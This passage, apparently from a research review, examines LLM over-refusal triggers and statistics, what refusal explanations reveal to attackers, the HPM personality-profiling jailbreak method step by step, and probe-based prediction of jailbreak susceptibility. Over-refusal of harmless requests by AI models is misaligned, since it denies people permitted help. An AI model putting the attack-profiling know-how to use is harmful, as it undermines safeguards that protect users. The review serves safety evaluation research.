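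For requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others, prediction accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because if a model refuses one wording out of three, a prediction that ignores the wording can be right at most two times in three. With three wordings, the only possible refusal rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the test could hardly have found requests that were refused 40% to 60% of the time. Gondil's report that there were almost none is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion that true ambiguity is rare. Locating the boundary between refusal and compliance takes many more variations of each request, and these have to be sent to the model, because its predictions of its own refusals are least reliable near the boundary.

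### Where triggers come from

Developers commonly teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Most of the content of a harmful request can be harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but in training they appear alongside a refusal. The model can learn to treat them as cues for refusing, and then refuse harmless requests that contain them.

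To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep everything else. GPT-4o then rewrote the results in three ways, each less like the original. They gave all the versions to two small models that they had trained on the harmful requests, mixed with ordinary ones. The models refused these shares:

| Version of the harmless request | Llama 3 8B (uncensored) | Llama 2 7B |
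|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new wording | 70.6% | 66.1% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Any number of details dropped | 45.4% | 31.7% |

Rewording alone made almost no difference, so the triggers in this experiment seem to be the objects and actions a request mentions, more than its exact words. But the last version is also vaguer, which may make it sound less risky. Before the extra training, Llama 2 refused 22.2% of the first version and 3.2% of the last, so the training explains only part of the drop in its refusals between versions. Llama 3 refused less than 4% of every version before training, so its results are easier to interpret.

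Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 built from the triggers, Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of everyday requests fell from 57% to 21%. The attack success rate on one set of harmful requests also rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, so the model lost some protection. The experiments used old models and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current models.

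Individual words can also affect refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that adding one unrelated word associated with harm raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models, and that the words with the most effect differed between models. A reassuring statement can also be a trigger. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a 2026 study of cybersecurity requests, found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they had authorisation. The study suggests this may be because attackers often make the same claim, so models learn to associate it with attacks.

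Over-refusal also varies by topic. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities.

### Kinds of refusal

A model may refuse because a request is harmful, because it lacks the ability, or because the request makes no sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for these differences in the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected 11 sets of prompts that draw different kinds of refusal, including one set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. For each set, they found a direction using the method Lu and colleagues used to find the Assistant Axis, with harmless prompts as the comparison.

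The resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests. But steering a model along any of the directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as by citing safety, saying that it was confused, or pointing out that it wasn't human.

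The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because at the reported strength Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts with every direction. Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal better. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. A map that counts all refusals alike would mix refusals from safety training with ordinary statements of what a model can't do.

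The reasons and style of models' refusals have also changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Models appealed to ethics or harm in about 70% of refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and cited a lack of ability in 1%. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models gave none in most of theirs. These models are among the oldest in the study, and their refusals often followed a template. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time. Claude Opus 3, from the same year as GPT-4o, already commented on the ethics of requests, so age doesn't fully explain the difference.

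Newer refusals also do more than decline. In 39% of refusals, the model also provided a safer alternative. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% two years later, so searching for apologies would now miss nearly all refusals. Some responses are neither clear refusals nor full answers. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models tended to hedge and then partly help with the study's riskiest questions.

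### What a refusal message discloses

A refusal that includes a reason indicates what the model objected to, so a prober can map the model's refusal triggers with fewer requests than bare refusals would require. Reasons also help honest users, who can then correct a misunderstanding or ask for something the model will provide. Li, Wang and colleagues cite research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

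*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how explaining rejections affects attackers and users. It tested a guardrail that checks the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The attacker was another model that read every rejection message and adapted to it. Replacing a fixed message with explanations raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 39.3%. The share of honest tasks that the agent completed under attack rose only from 58.6% to 60.1%, so the attacker gained much more than the user. In a separate test with fixed attacks that couldn't adapt to the messages, explanations raised the attack success rate by just 1.5 points, which suggests that most of the nine-point increase came from the attacker reading the explanations.

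Explanations don't have to help attackers this much. The researchers also trained a guardrail against an attacker that read its messages. Attacks on this guardrail succeeded 31.1% of the time, and the agent completed 68.4% of honest tasks. Because the training also changed which actions the guardrail blocked, they ran another comparison, with a stronger guardrail model, in which only the messages differed. Replacing a fixed message with the trained ones raised task completion from 60.1% to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%. The useful messages pointed to what the user had authorised, without naming a condition that an attacker could pretend to meet. Man and colleagues trained each version only once, and a chatbot usually has no separate record of what its user authorised, so the result may not carry over to ordinary refusals.

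A refusal can also reveal the information it is meant to protect. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models revealed a protected value in 52 of 895 adversarial trials, and in 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while refusing to share it.

### Refusing the harmless and answering the harmful

A refusal map can show two errors, and they need separate measurements. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define them as

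over-refusal rate = (harmless requests refused) ÷ (harmless requests sent)

harmful compliance rate = (harmful requests given an unsafe answer) ÷ (harmful requests sent).

Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation between the two was −0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate link is still possible. But individual models show that every combination occurs:

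| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

*SSP-Bench* seems to contradict this, with a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but the two results measure different things. A model can answer a harmful request harmlessly, which Hasan and Biswas count as safe. A model like Qwen-2.5-7B can therefore refuse little and still rarely produce anything harmful.

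Even a strong correlation between models wouldn't show where a particular model is weak. Over-refusal on a topic means the model reacts to a harmless cue that the requests share. Harmful requests on the same topic may lack that cue, or they may contain it, in which case the model refuses them too. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, one of its highest rates for any group. Its rate of harmful compliance for that group was also among its highest, though only 0.19%.

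Matched requests that differ only in risk give a better map. Weidener and colleagues built their questions this way and scored each model with Youden's J, the share of risky requests it refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

Harmless probes are enough to measure over-refusal, and the two judge models that Hasan and Biswas used gave similar over-refusal results. Measuring harmful compliance requires harmful requests, and the judges often disagreed on this measure.

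## Does a personality profile show how to attack a model?

Liu and Lin (2025), in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, attack language models with a method called Human-like Psychological Manipulation (HPM). It scores a target model on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and uses the scores to choose an approach. HPM succeeded in 78% to 97% of attempts, depending on the target, but the experiments don't show that it works because of the profile. Other studies have found that models' scores on personality questionnaires predict their behaviour poorly.

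### From five scores to an attack

HPM needs only black-box access and works in five steps:

1. The attacker asks the target harmless, open-ended questions, many of them about everyday situations.
2. A judge model reads the answers and scores the target from 1 to 5 on each trait, where 3 is neutral.
3. The attacker picks the trait whose score is furthest from 3. If V(d) is the score on trait d, this is the trait with the largest |V(d) − 3|.
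4. The attacker looks up this trait, and whether it is high or low, in a table of success rates, and takes the class of approach with the highest rate.
5. An attacking model breaks the approach into smaller goals and pursues them over several turns, until a judge counts a success or the turns run out.

In HPM, the profile z is the five scores, and the selection rule π is the table. The attacking model adapts its messages to the target's replies, but HPM has no update rule, so it doesn't revise the profile or try another approach when the chosen one keeps failing.

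Choosing the most extreme trait makes the method sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose a target's true scores are 4.3 on one trait and 4.2 on another, with the rest closer to 3. If each measured score has a standard error of 0.2, the two traits will be ranked in the wrong order about 36% of the time, and HPM will then use the wrong part of the table. The rule also assumes that the most extreme trait is the most useful to an attacker. A trait close to neutral could matter more for safety, but HPM would not use it.

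Liu and Lin built the table by giving GPT-4 eleven personas in turn and testing the approaches on each. HPM therefore assumes that a model that has a trait by default responds as GPT-4 does when it plays a character with that trait. The results in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* give reason to doubt this, because a persona's effect depended on both the attack and the model. One persona raised an attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, but it raised another attack's rate by only 4 percentage points and left a third unchanged. On Llama-3.1-8B, a persona cut one attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. The table can record how results differ between attacks, but because it was built on GPT-4 alone, it can't show how they differ between models.

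Profiling is also useful only if targets have different profiles. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to six base models and to the chat versions trained from them. The chat versions rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism. If post-training pushes most chat models towards the same personality, the table will return the same approach for most of them, and an attacker could use that approach without profiling them. The main text of Liu and Lin's paper doesn't list the targets' default scores, so a reader can't tell how often the profile changed the choice of approach.

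### The lead over an attack without a profile

Liu and Lin tested HPM with 100 harmful requests on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The closest competitor was PAP, which also relies on persuasion but uses fixed templates and no profile. HPM did better than PAP on all five models, by 2.6 to 6.2 percentage points.

Liu and Lin report averages of 88.10% for HPM and 87.42% for PAP, but the results for the five models average 89.9% and 85.7%. HPM therefore leads by 4.2 points if the individual results are right, but by only 0.7 if the reported averages are. The 88.10% may come from the wrong row, because it is also HPM's average against targets protected by one of the defences in the study. HPM's result on GPT-4o-mini is 89.5% in one table and 86.9% in another. PAP's reported average would be correct if its result on Gemini-2-Flash were 80.3% instead of 71.5%,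 and PAP would then beat HPM on that model. With errors of this size, a lead of a few points is not strong evidence that HPM works better than PAP.

Even if HPM's four-point lead over PAP were reliable, we couldn't credit it to the profile alone, because HPM also plans ahead and attacks over several turns, while PAP sends a single prompt. All five target models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

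### What the ablation shows

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to see how much each part contributes. HPM had a success rate of 0.88 in full, 0.73 without planning, and about 0.53 when random or fixed strategies replaced profiling. Profiling therefore seems to add about 35 percentage points, more than twice as much as planning.

However, Liu and Lin ran the ablation on models with assigned personas, not on models in their default character. Each target played a sycophant, an anxious perfectionist or a Machiavellian, all defined by extreme traits. Such personas should be easy to profile, and the table of approaches also came from assigned personas. At most, the ablation shows that HPM can identify a character written into the prompt and choose an approach that suits it. That could matter for products that give a model a strong personality, such as companion apps. An ordinary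 assistant may have milder traits, which would be harder to tell apart.

The version without profiling was also surprisingly weak. Liu and Lin tested PAP on the same three personas in another experiment, and the average success rates were:

| Target | PAP (no profile, no planning) | Full HPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 91.0% | 5.4 points |
| Gemini-2-Flash | 77.3% | 81.3% | 4.0 points |
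| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.6% | 97.2% | 8.6 points |

PAP had neither a profile nor a planner, yet it scored far higher than the 53% HPM reached with a planner but no profile. The comparison isn't exact because the text doesn't name the ablation's target model, but PAP's lowest score for any of these personas on any of the three models was 68.9%. A competent attack without a profile came within 4 to 9 points of the full method, so the 35-point gap in the ablation greatly overstates what profiling adds.

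Choosing strategies at random could explain much of the gap. Suppose three strategies succeed 88%, 50% and 20% of the time on every target. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 53% of the time, and an attacker who always uses the best one succeeds 88% of the time. These two rates match the ablation's, but in this example the targets don't differ, so a profile would be useless.

Real targets do seem to differ. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that four models were vulnerable to different kinds of persuasion. The evidence came from the outcomes of attacks, not trait scores, and the paper calls its psychological interpretation a conjecture. To show that trait scores help, an experiment would have to compare HPM with the single approach that works best on average, using the same planner and number of turns, on models with no assigned persona.

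### Reliability and predictive validity

A personality score can guide an attack only if it measures something stable that is related to behaviour. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms. Test–retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same test, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between different wordings of the test, and internal consistency is agreement between the items meant to measure one trait.

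Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the behaviour it is supposed to predict, usually expressed as a correlation. Reliability limits it, because random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. If the test has reliability r₁ and the measure of behaviour has reliability r₂, the highest correlation a study can expect to observe is

√(r₁ × r₂).

If a test has a reliability of 0.40 and the measure of behaviour is perfect, the correlation between them can be at most √0.40, or about 0.63. Established questionnaires for people usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90.

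Lin cites studies in which trivial changes to how a question was presented, such as new labels for the answer options, made models change their answers over 70% of the time. Personality profiles differed depending on the order of the scale and whether the options had letters or numbers. Some models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

It is much easier to get the same score twice from one version of a test. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most probable next word, so repeated runs are almost identical. But people seldom use chatbots at that setting, so the scores may not represent ordinary use. Averaging many runs also makes a score more precise, but it doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model every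 question 30 times, and the scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more. Yet direct statements and short scenarios that targeted the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

High internal consistency can be misleading too. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that ordinary questionnaire items make it obvious which trait they measure, so a model can give consistent, socially desirable answers. When they rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

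### Do models behave as they describe themselves?

The Big Five might predict models' behaviour poorly because psychologists designed the traits for people. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models from 17 developers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 responses.

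The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so unreliability can't explain the low figure. The human raters also agreed fairly well with the model judges (0.51).

Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, is the factor most relevant to an attacker. People rated it more reliably than any other factor, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its confidence interval includes zero. With 25 models, many of them related, and only 20 prompts, the study could easily have missed a modest link for a single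 factor, but its results make a strong link across all five factors very unlikely.

Big Five scores predict a model's behaviour no better. Han and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behaviour in tests of risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

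Self-reports can still predict behaviour under some conditions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for these conditions with 11 models and four similar tasks. They compared the Big Five with questions about the behaviour in the task, such as what the model intended to do in a card game involving risk. They also compared asking in the same conversation as the task with asking in a separate one. To get many data points for each model, they varied its temperature, random seed and system prompt, then correlated its answers with its behaviour across these settings.

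The Big Five predicted nothing, even in the same conversation. Of 88 correlations, 3 were significant and only 1 of those had the expected sign, while chance alone would produce about 4 significant results. The specific questions did much better in the same conversation:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
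| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average for the first three tasks in the same conversation was 0.40, similar to results for people. The relation was reversed for implicit bias, so a model showed more bias in settings where it stated a stronger intention to avoid it.

The link between self-reports and sycophantic behaviour disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The self-reports were fairly consistent between the two arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but the sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced the behaviour. In a single conversation, the model's answers about deferring to others are still in its context when the task begins. When the researchers combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations.

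This is a problem for an attacker who profiles a target in one conversation and attacks it in another. It also makes the results for HPM harder to interpret. Liu and Lin write that the profiling questions can be asked within a continuing conversation with the target, but their published algorithm starts the attack with an empty history. If the questions and the attack did share a conversation, profiling might have helped by changing the target's behaviour, even if the scores were useless.

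Assigning a persona doesn't restore the link between a model's self-reports and its behaviour. In Kocielnik and colleagues' study, personas generally made self-reports more stable across conversations, but no model that had lost the link regained it. Han and colleagues found that an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy (a coefficient of 0.03, p = 0.67). Shah and colleagues did find a correlation between a persona's agreeableness and sycophancy, but 0.87 was their highest value, so the effect may be much weaker in a typical model. The tests of persona susceptibility found that personas can change whether a model answers harmful requests, but a model's description of itself in character doesn't show by how much.

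### Scoring what a model does

HPM avoids some of these problems because it scores the target's answers to open-ended questions, which are samples of behaviour, rather than asking the target to rate its own personality. The evidence against questionnaires therefore doesn't apply to it directly, and the two methods can differ greatly.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with situational judgement tests, which describe a dilemma and ask what to do. The researchers turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. Three people checked every scenario, and ten more chose the better action. The researchers gave each scenario to 25 models, 20 times per model, and used a judge model to identify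 which action each answer recommended.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This result covers only scenarios on which people disagreed, so the models couldn't just pick an obviously right answer. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait.

Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, a model's 20 recommendations for the same scenario agreed more than 90% of the time on average. But different models also gave similar recommendations. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models, agreement never fell below 83%, where an even split would be 50%. A profile based on such scenarios could be highly reliable and still give an attacker little reason to treat the models differently. The prompt told the models to choose one action,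 because otherwise they usually said that both were possible. Without this instruction, the scores might measure how much a model hedges.

Song and colleagues measured behaviour differently, by calculating the probability that each of eight models assigned to prepared responses to realistic user queries. People had already linked these responses to particular traits. A long and a short Big Five questionnaire ranked a model's traits in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The rankings from response probabilities had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.11 with the questionnaires. Results for single models are very noisy because each ranking covers only five traits. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, did predict which of the prepared responses they found similar to their own thinking.

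Song and colleagues chose prepared responses because labelling free-form answers with traits is highly prone to error. HPM depends on such labelling, with GPT-4 as the judge. In Contreras's results, model judges agreed with people moderately well overall, but the correlation was only 0.25 for deference, and the judges' verbosity ratings mostly followed word count (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings). For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated more strongly with the judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). An attacker who checked a judge's trait scores against a questionnaire might therefore find good agreement and wrongly conclude that the scores were accurate.

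A more basic flaw is that several of HPM's questions ask outright for the behaviour they are supposed to detect, such as a detailed plan or a brief answer. Lin warns that a prompt which specifies the task too strongly may measure how well a model follows instructions instead of how it tends to behave. For each trait, Liu and Lin use some questions meant to bring out the high end and others meant to bring out the low end. A model that does as it is told will score high on the first kind and low on the second. If the two kinds are equally common, its average will be close to the neutral score of 3 on every trait. Which trait was furthest from neutral would then depend largely on chance, and the better the target followed instructions, the less its profile would show about how it tends to behave.

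Better questions could fix this, and scored behaviour is a more promising basis for a profile than self-description. But none of these studies tests whether a model's default trait scores indicate which approach will succeed against it, as HPM assumes. Testing this would require trait scores and attack results for dozens of models without assigned personas. A tester could also leave out the traits and try to predict jailbreaks directly from numerical representations of a model's answers.

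## Can a few questions predict how easily a model breaks?

A few probes can predict a model's overall attack success rate fairly well if researchers have already tested many other models on the same probes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts the rate by finding which tested models the new one resembles. Item response theory, which comes from exam design, predicts it by accounting for how hard each probe is. Neither method is much use for predicting which attack will work.

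### Placing models on a map

A full test of one model in the study by Helm and colleagues takes 2,622 probes, and a developer who changes the weights or the system prompt has to start again. Their method replaces most of those probes with saved results from other models. It assumes that models which respond alike also break alike, and it works in five steps:

1. Send the new model m probes, and look up the reference models' saved responses to the same probes.
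2. Turn every response into an embedding. If a model answered a probe several times, average its embeddings for that probe.
3. Measure how far apart each pair of models is. If μᵢₖ is model i's average embedding for probe k, the distance between models i and j is

   D(i, j) = √[(‖μᵢ₁ − μⱼ₁‖² + … + ‖μᵢₘ − μⱼₘ‖²) ÷ m].

4. Give each model a position in a space with few dimensions (usually eight), so that the distances between positions match D as closely as possible. The same technique, multidimensional scaling, can draw a map of cities from a table of the distances between them.
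5. Predict the new model's attack success rate from the positions and known rates of the reference models, for example by averaging the rates of its five nearest neighbours.

Helm and colleagues call this arrangement of models a behavioural geometry. The new model's position in it is a behavioural profile with eight entries, none of which corresponds to a named disposition.

The probes also give a direct estimate, which is the share of them that succeeded. The researchers combine the two:

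prediction = α × (directly observed rate) + (1 − α) × (rate predicted from the map).

They choose the weight α by trying different values on the reference models. The average α was 0.17 with one probe and 0.84 with 50, so the direct estimate counts for more as the number of probes increases.

For example, take two probes and embeddings of only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands). The new model is N, and A, B and C are reference models:

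| Model | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Distance from N | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – | unknown |
| A | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.1 | 60% |
| B | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.2 | 50% |
| C | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.0 | 10% |

The distance from N to A is √[(0.1² + 0.1²) ÷ 2] = 0.1. The two nearest neighbours, A and B, have an average rate of 55%. Suppose both probes succeeded against N, so the directly observed rate is 100%. With α = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 55% = 64%.

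### How much the map adds

Helm and colleagues sent their probes to 82 models from 24 providers, then dropped three models with incomplete responses. Each probe was the final message of a longer attack, sent on its own. They split the remaining 79 models at random into 50 reference models and 29 test models, then predicted the test models' rates. They did this for 200 splits.

One task was to identify the quarter of models with the highest attack success rates. The researchers scored this with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Models are ranked from most to least vulnerable according to the predictions. At each truly vulnerable model, the precision is the share of models up to that point in the ranking, including that one, that are truly vulnerable. The AUPRC is roughly the average of these precisions. If two of eight models are vulnerable and the ranking puts them first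 and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the AUPRC is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. When a quarter of the models are vulnerable, a random ranking of a large group scores 0.25. Random rankings of small groups score slightly higher, averaging about 0.32 with 7 vulnerable models out of 29.

The combined prediction reached an AUPRC of 0.94 with 50 probes, about 98% fewer than the full test, and 0.84 with ten. Both are far above chance, but the map contributed little to the 0.94. With 50 probes, most of the weight was on the directly observed rate, and the map alone scored 0.87. Adding the map to direct sampling reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with 5 probes, 2.4 with 10 and only 0.3 with 50. The 0.94 therefore mostly shows that 50 random probes are enough to find the most vulnerable of these models.

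Sampling error explains the pattern. If a model's true rate is 50%, the directly observed rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ m), which is 22 points with 5 probes and 7 points with 50. Almost any sensible guess improves an estimate as noisy as the first, even the average rate of all the other models. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, tested the map on ordinary benchmarks and included that guess for comparison. On medical exam questions, the average errors in percentage points were:

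| Questions asked | Average of other models | Direct sampling | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 42.9 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

With one question, the map beats direct sampling by 31 points, but a guess that ignores the model's answer beats direct sampling by 30. The map is most useful with 4 to 16 questions, where it clearly beats both alternatives. On mathematics with 64 questions, the map alone had an error of 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for direct sampling. In the jailbreak study, every method beat the average of the other models once it had five probes, so the map contains some information about safety.

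Harmless probes worked about as well as harmful ones. Helm and colleagues built a separate map from each of 12 categories of probe, 11 harmful and one harmless, and used each map to predict success rates in every category. The harmless map ranked near the middle of the harmful ones. An attacker might therefore be able to estimate a model's vulnerability without sending anything that a filter would block. However, the harmless probes resembled harmful requests in form or style, so they may have worked by provoking over-refusal, and small talk might reveal much less.

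The success rates are rough. The main judge counted a response as a successful attack if it had at least ten characters and none of 30 refusal phrases, so it missed refusals in newer styles. It gave an average success rate of 51.3%, compared with 22.6% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The full set of probes also included the 254 harmless ones, which a model can answer without failing. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their rates, because the two judges ranked them similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87). The predictions also worked about equally well with either judge.

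### Models unlike any before

Helm, Johnson and Priebe prove that, with enough reference models, predicting a new model's score from its nearest neighbour gives a lower error than direct sampling from a subset of the questions. The proof assumes that scores change smoothly across the map, so two models at distance d differ in score by at most γd for some constant γ. It also assumes that a large enough collection will include a reference model very close to the new one. If every measured position is within c of the true position, and the nearest neighbour appears to be at distance δ, the error is at most γ(2c + δ). More reference models reduce δ, and more responses from each model reduce c.

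The guarantee holds only if the model's responses are deterministic or each probe is repeated a very large number of times. The jailbreak study used a temperature of 1 and one response per probe, so the experiment supports the method there, but the proof does not.

The assumption about close neighbours is doubtful for a new frontier model. An average of neighbours' rates can't be lower than the lowest rate among the reference models, so the prediction would be too high for a model more robust than all of them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation on capability benchmarks, calibrating several shortened tests on weaker models and applying them to the strongest 30%. All but one of the shortened tests did worse than a plain random sample of questions.

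The random splits in the jailbreak study also made the task easier, because a test model could have a close relative among the references. The 79 models included three versions of GPT-4o, for example. The study of ordinary benchmarks held out whole families of models, which better indicates how well the method would work on a model from a new developer. But the combined prediction was more accurate than the average rate for models from the same provider, so its accuracy didn't come only from family similarity.

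Another restriction is that every model must have answered the same probes. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, remove this restriction by comparing responses to similar questions as well as identical ones. They measure how alike two models are by averaging these comparisons over all pairs of questions, giving more weight to pairs that are similar. On 16 capability tasks, this lowered the average error from 11.6 to 7.0 points with one question per task, and from 7.8 to 6.0 with eight. If it works as well for jailbreaks, a searcher could build a map from whatever old test results were available.

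### One model with a hundred system prompts

Helm and colleagues repeated their experiment on a single small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 system prompts. Another model wrote the prompts to imitate real products. Some gave safety guidelines, and others set a tone, a persona, an output format or a specialist subject. The attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, although the weights never changed.

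As with sycophancy, a profile of the bare model may not hold for a product built on it. Part of the range may come from the keyword judge, since a prompt that changes a model's tone can also change the words it uses to refuse. A larger model might also react differently to its system prompt.

The most vulnerable versions were harder to predict than the most vulnerable separate models. The combined prediction had an AUPRC of 0.62 with 5 probes, 0.73 with 10 and 0.86 with 50. That is still well above chance, so a company could use a few dozen probes to decide which of its configurations need a full test first.

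### The Rasch model

Five successes in ten attempts mean one thing if the probes were easy to resist and another if they were hard. Item response theory takes this into account. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ and each probe a difficulty b. In safety tests, the "correct" answer is a safe response, so θ measures robustness and b measures how hard the probe is to resist. The probability of a safe response is

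P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

According to *CurveShift* (2026), the probability of a safe response depends only on the gap between the model's ability (θ) and the probe's difficulty (b). A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of responding safely to a probe with b = 0, 50% when b = 1 and 27% when b = 2.

To fit the Rasch model, researchers record which models responded safely to which probes, then find the model abilities and probe difficulties that best explain the results. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a probe's average failure rate, though a simpler measure of difficulty, leaves out how capable the failing models were. Once the difficulties are known, a few probes are enough to estimate a new model's ability.

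Suppose two models each respond safely to three of five probes. The first model's probes all have a difficulty of −1, and the second's all have a difficulty of 2. The best estimate of ability is the difficulty plus ln(3/2), or about −0.6 for the first model and 2.4 for the second. On a probe with a difficulty of 0, the Rasch model predicts safe responses 36% of the time from the first and 92% from the second, despite their equal raw scores.

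In the jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues, the Rasch model predicted attack success rates better than the map alone with ten or more probes. A weighted combination of the map, the Rasch model and the directly observed rate was more accurate than any of the three at every number of probes. With five probes, its average error was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model. The map and the Rasch model seem to use partly different information. The Rasch model needs a judge's verdict on each of the new model's responses, while the map uses only their text, which is an advantage when the judge is unreliable.

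The Rasch model also assumes that all probes separate robust models from vulnerable ones equally well. A common extension gives each probe its own discrimination, a, and replaces θ − b in the formula with a(θ − b). When a is high, the chance of a safe response rises steeply around θ = b. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted both versions to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight. It still scored better on seven under one criterion that penalises extra parameters heavily, so the simpler version is defensible with fewer than 200 models.

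### Tests that choose their next question

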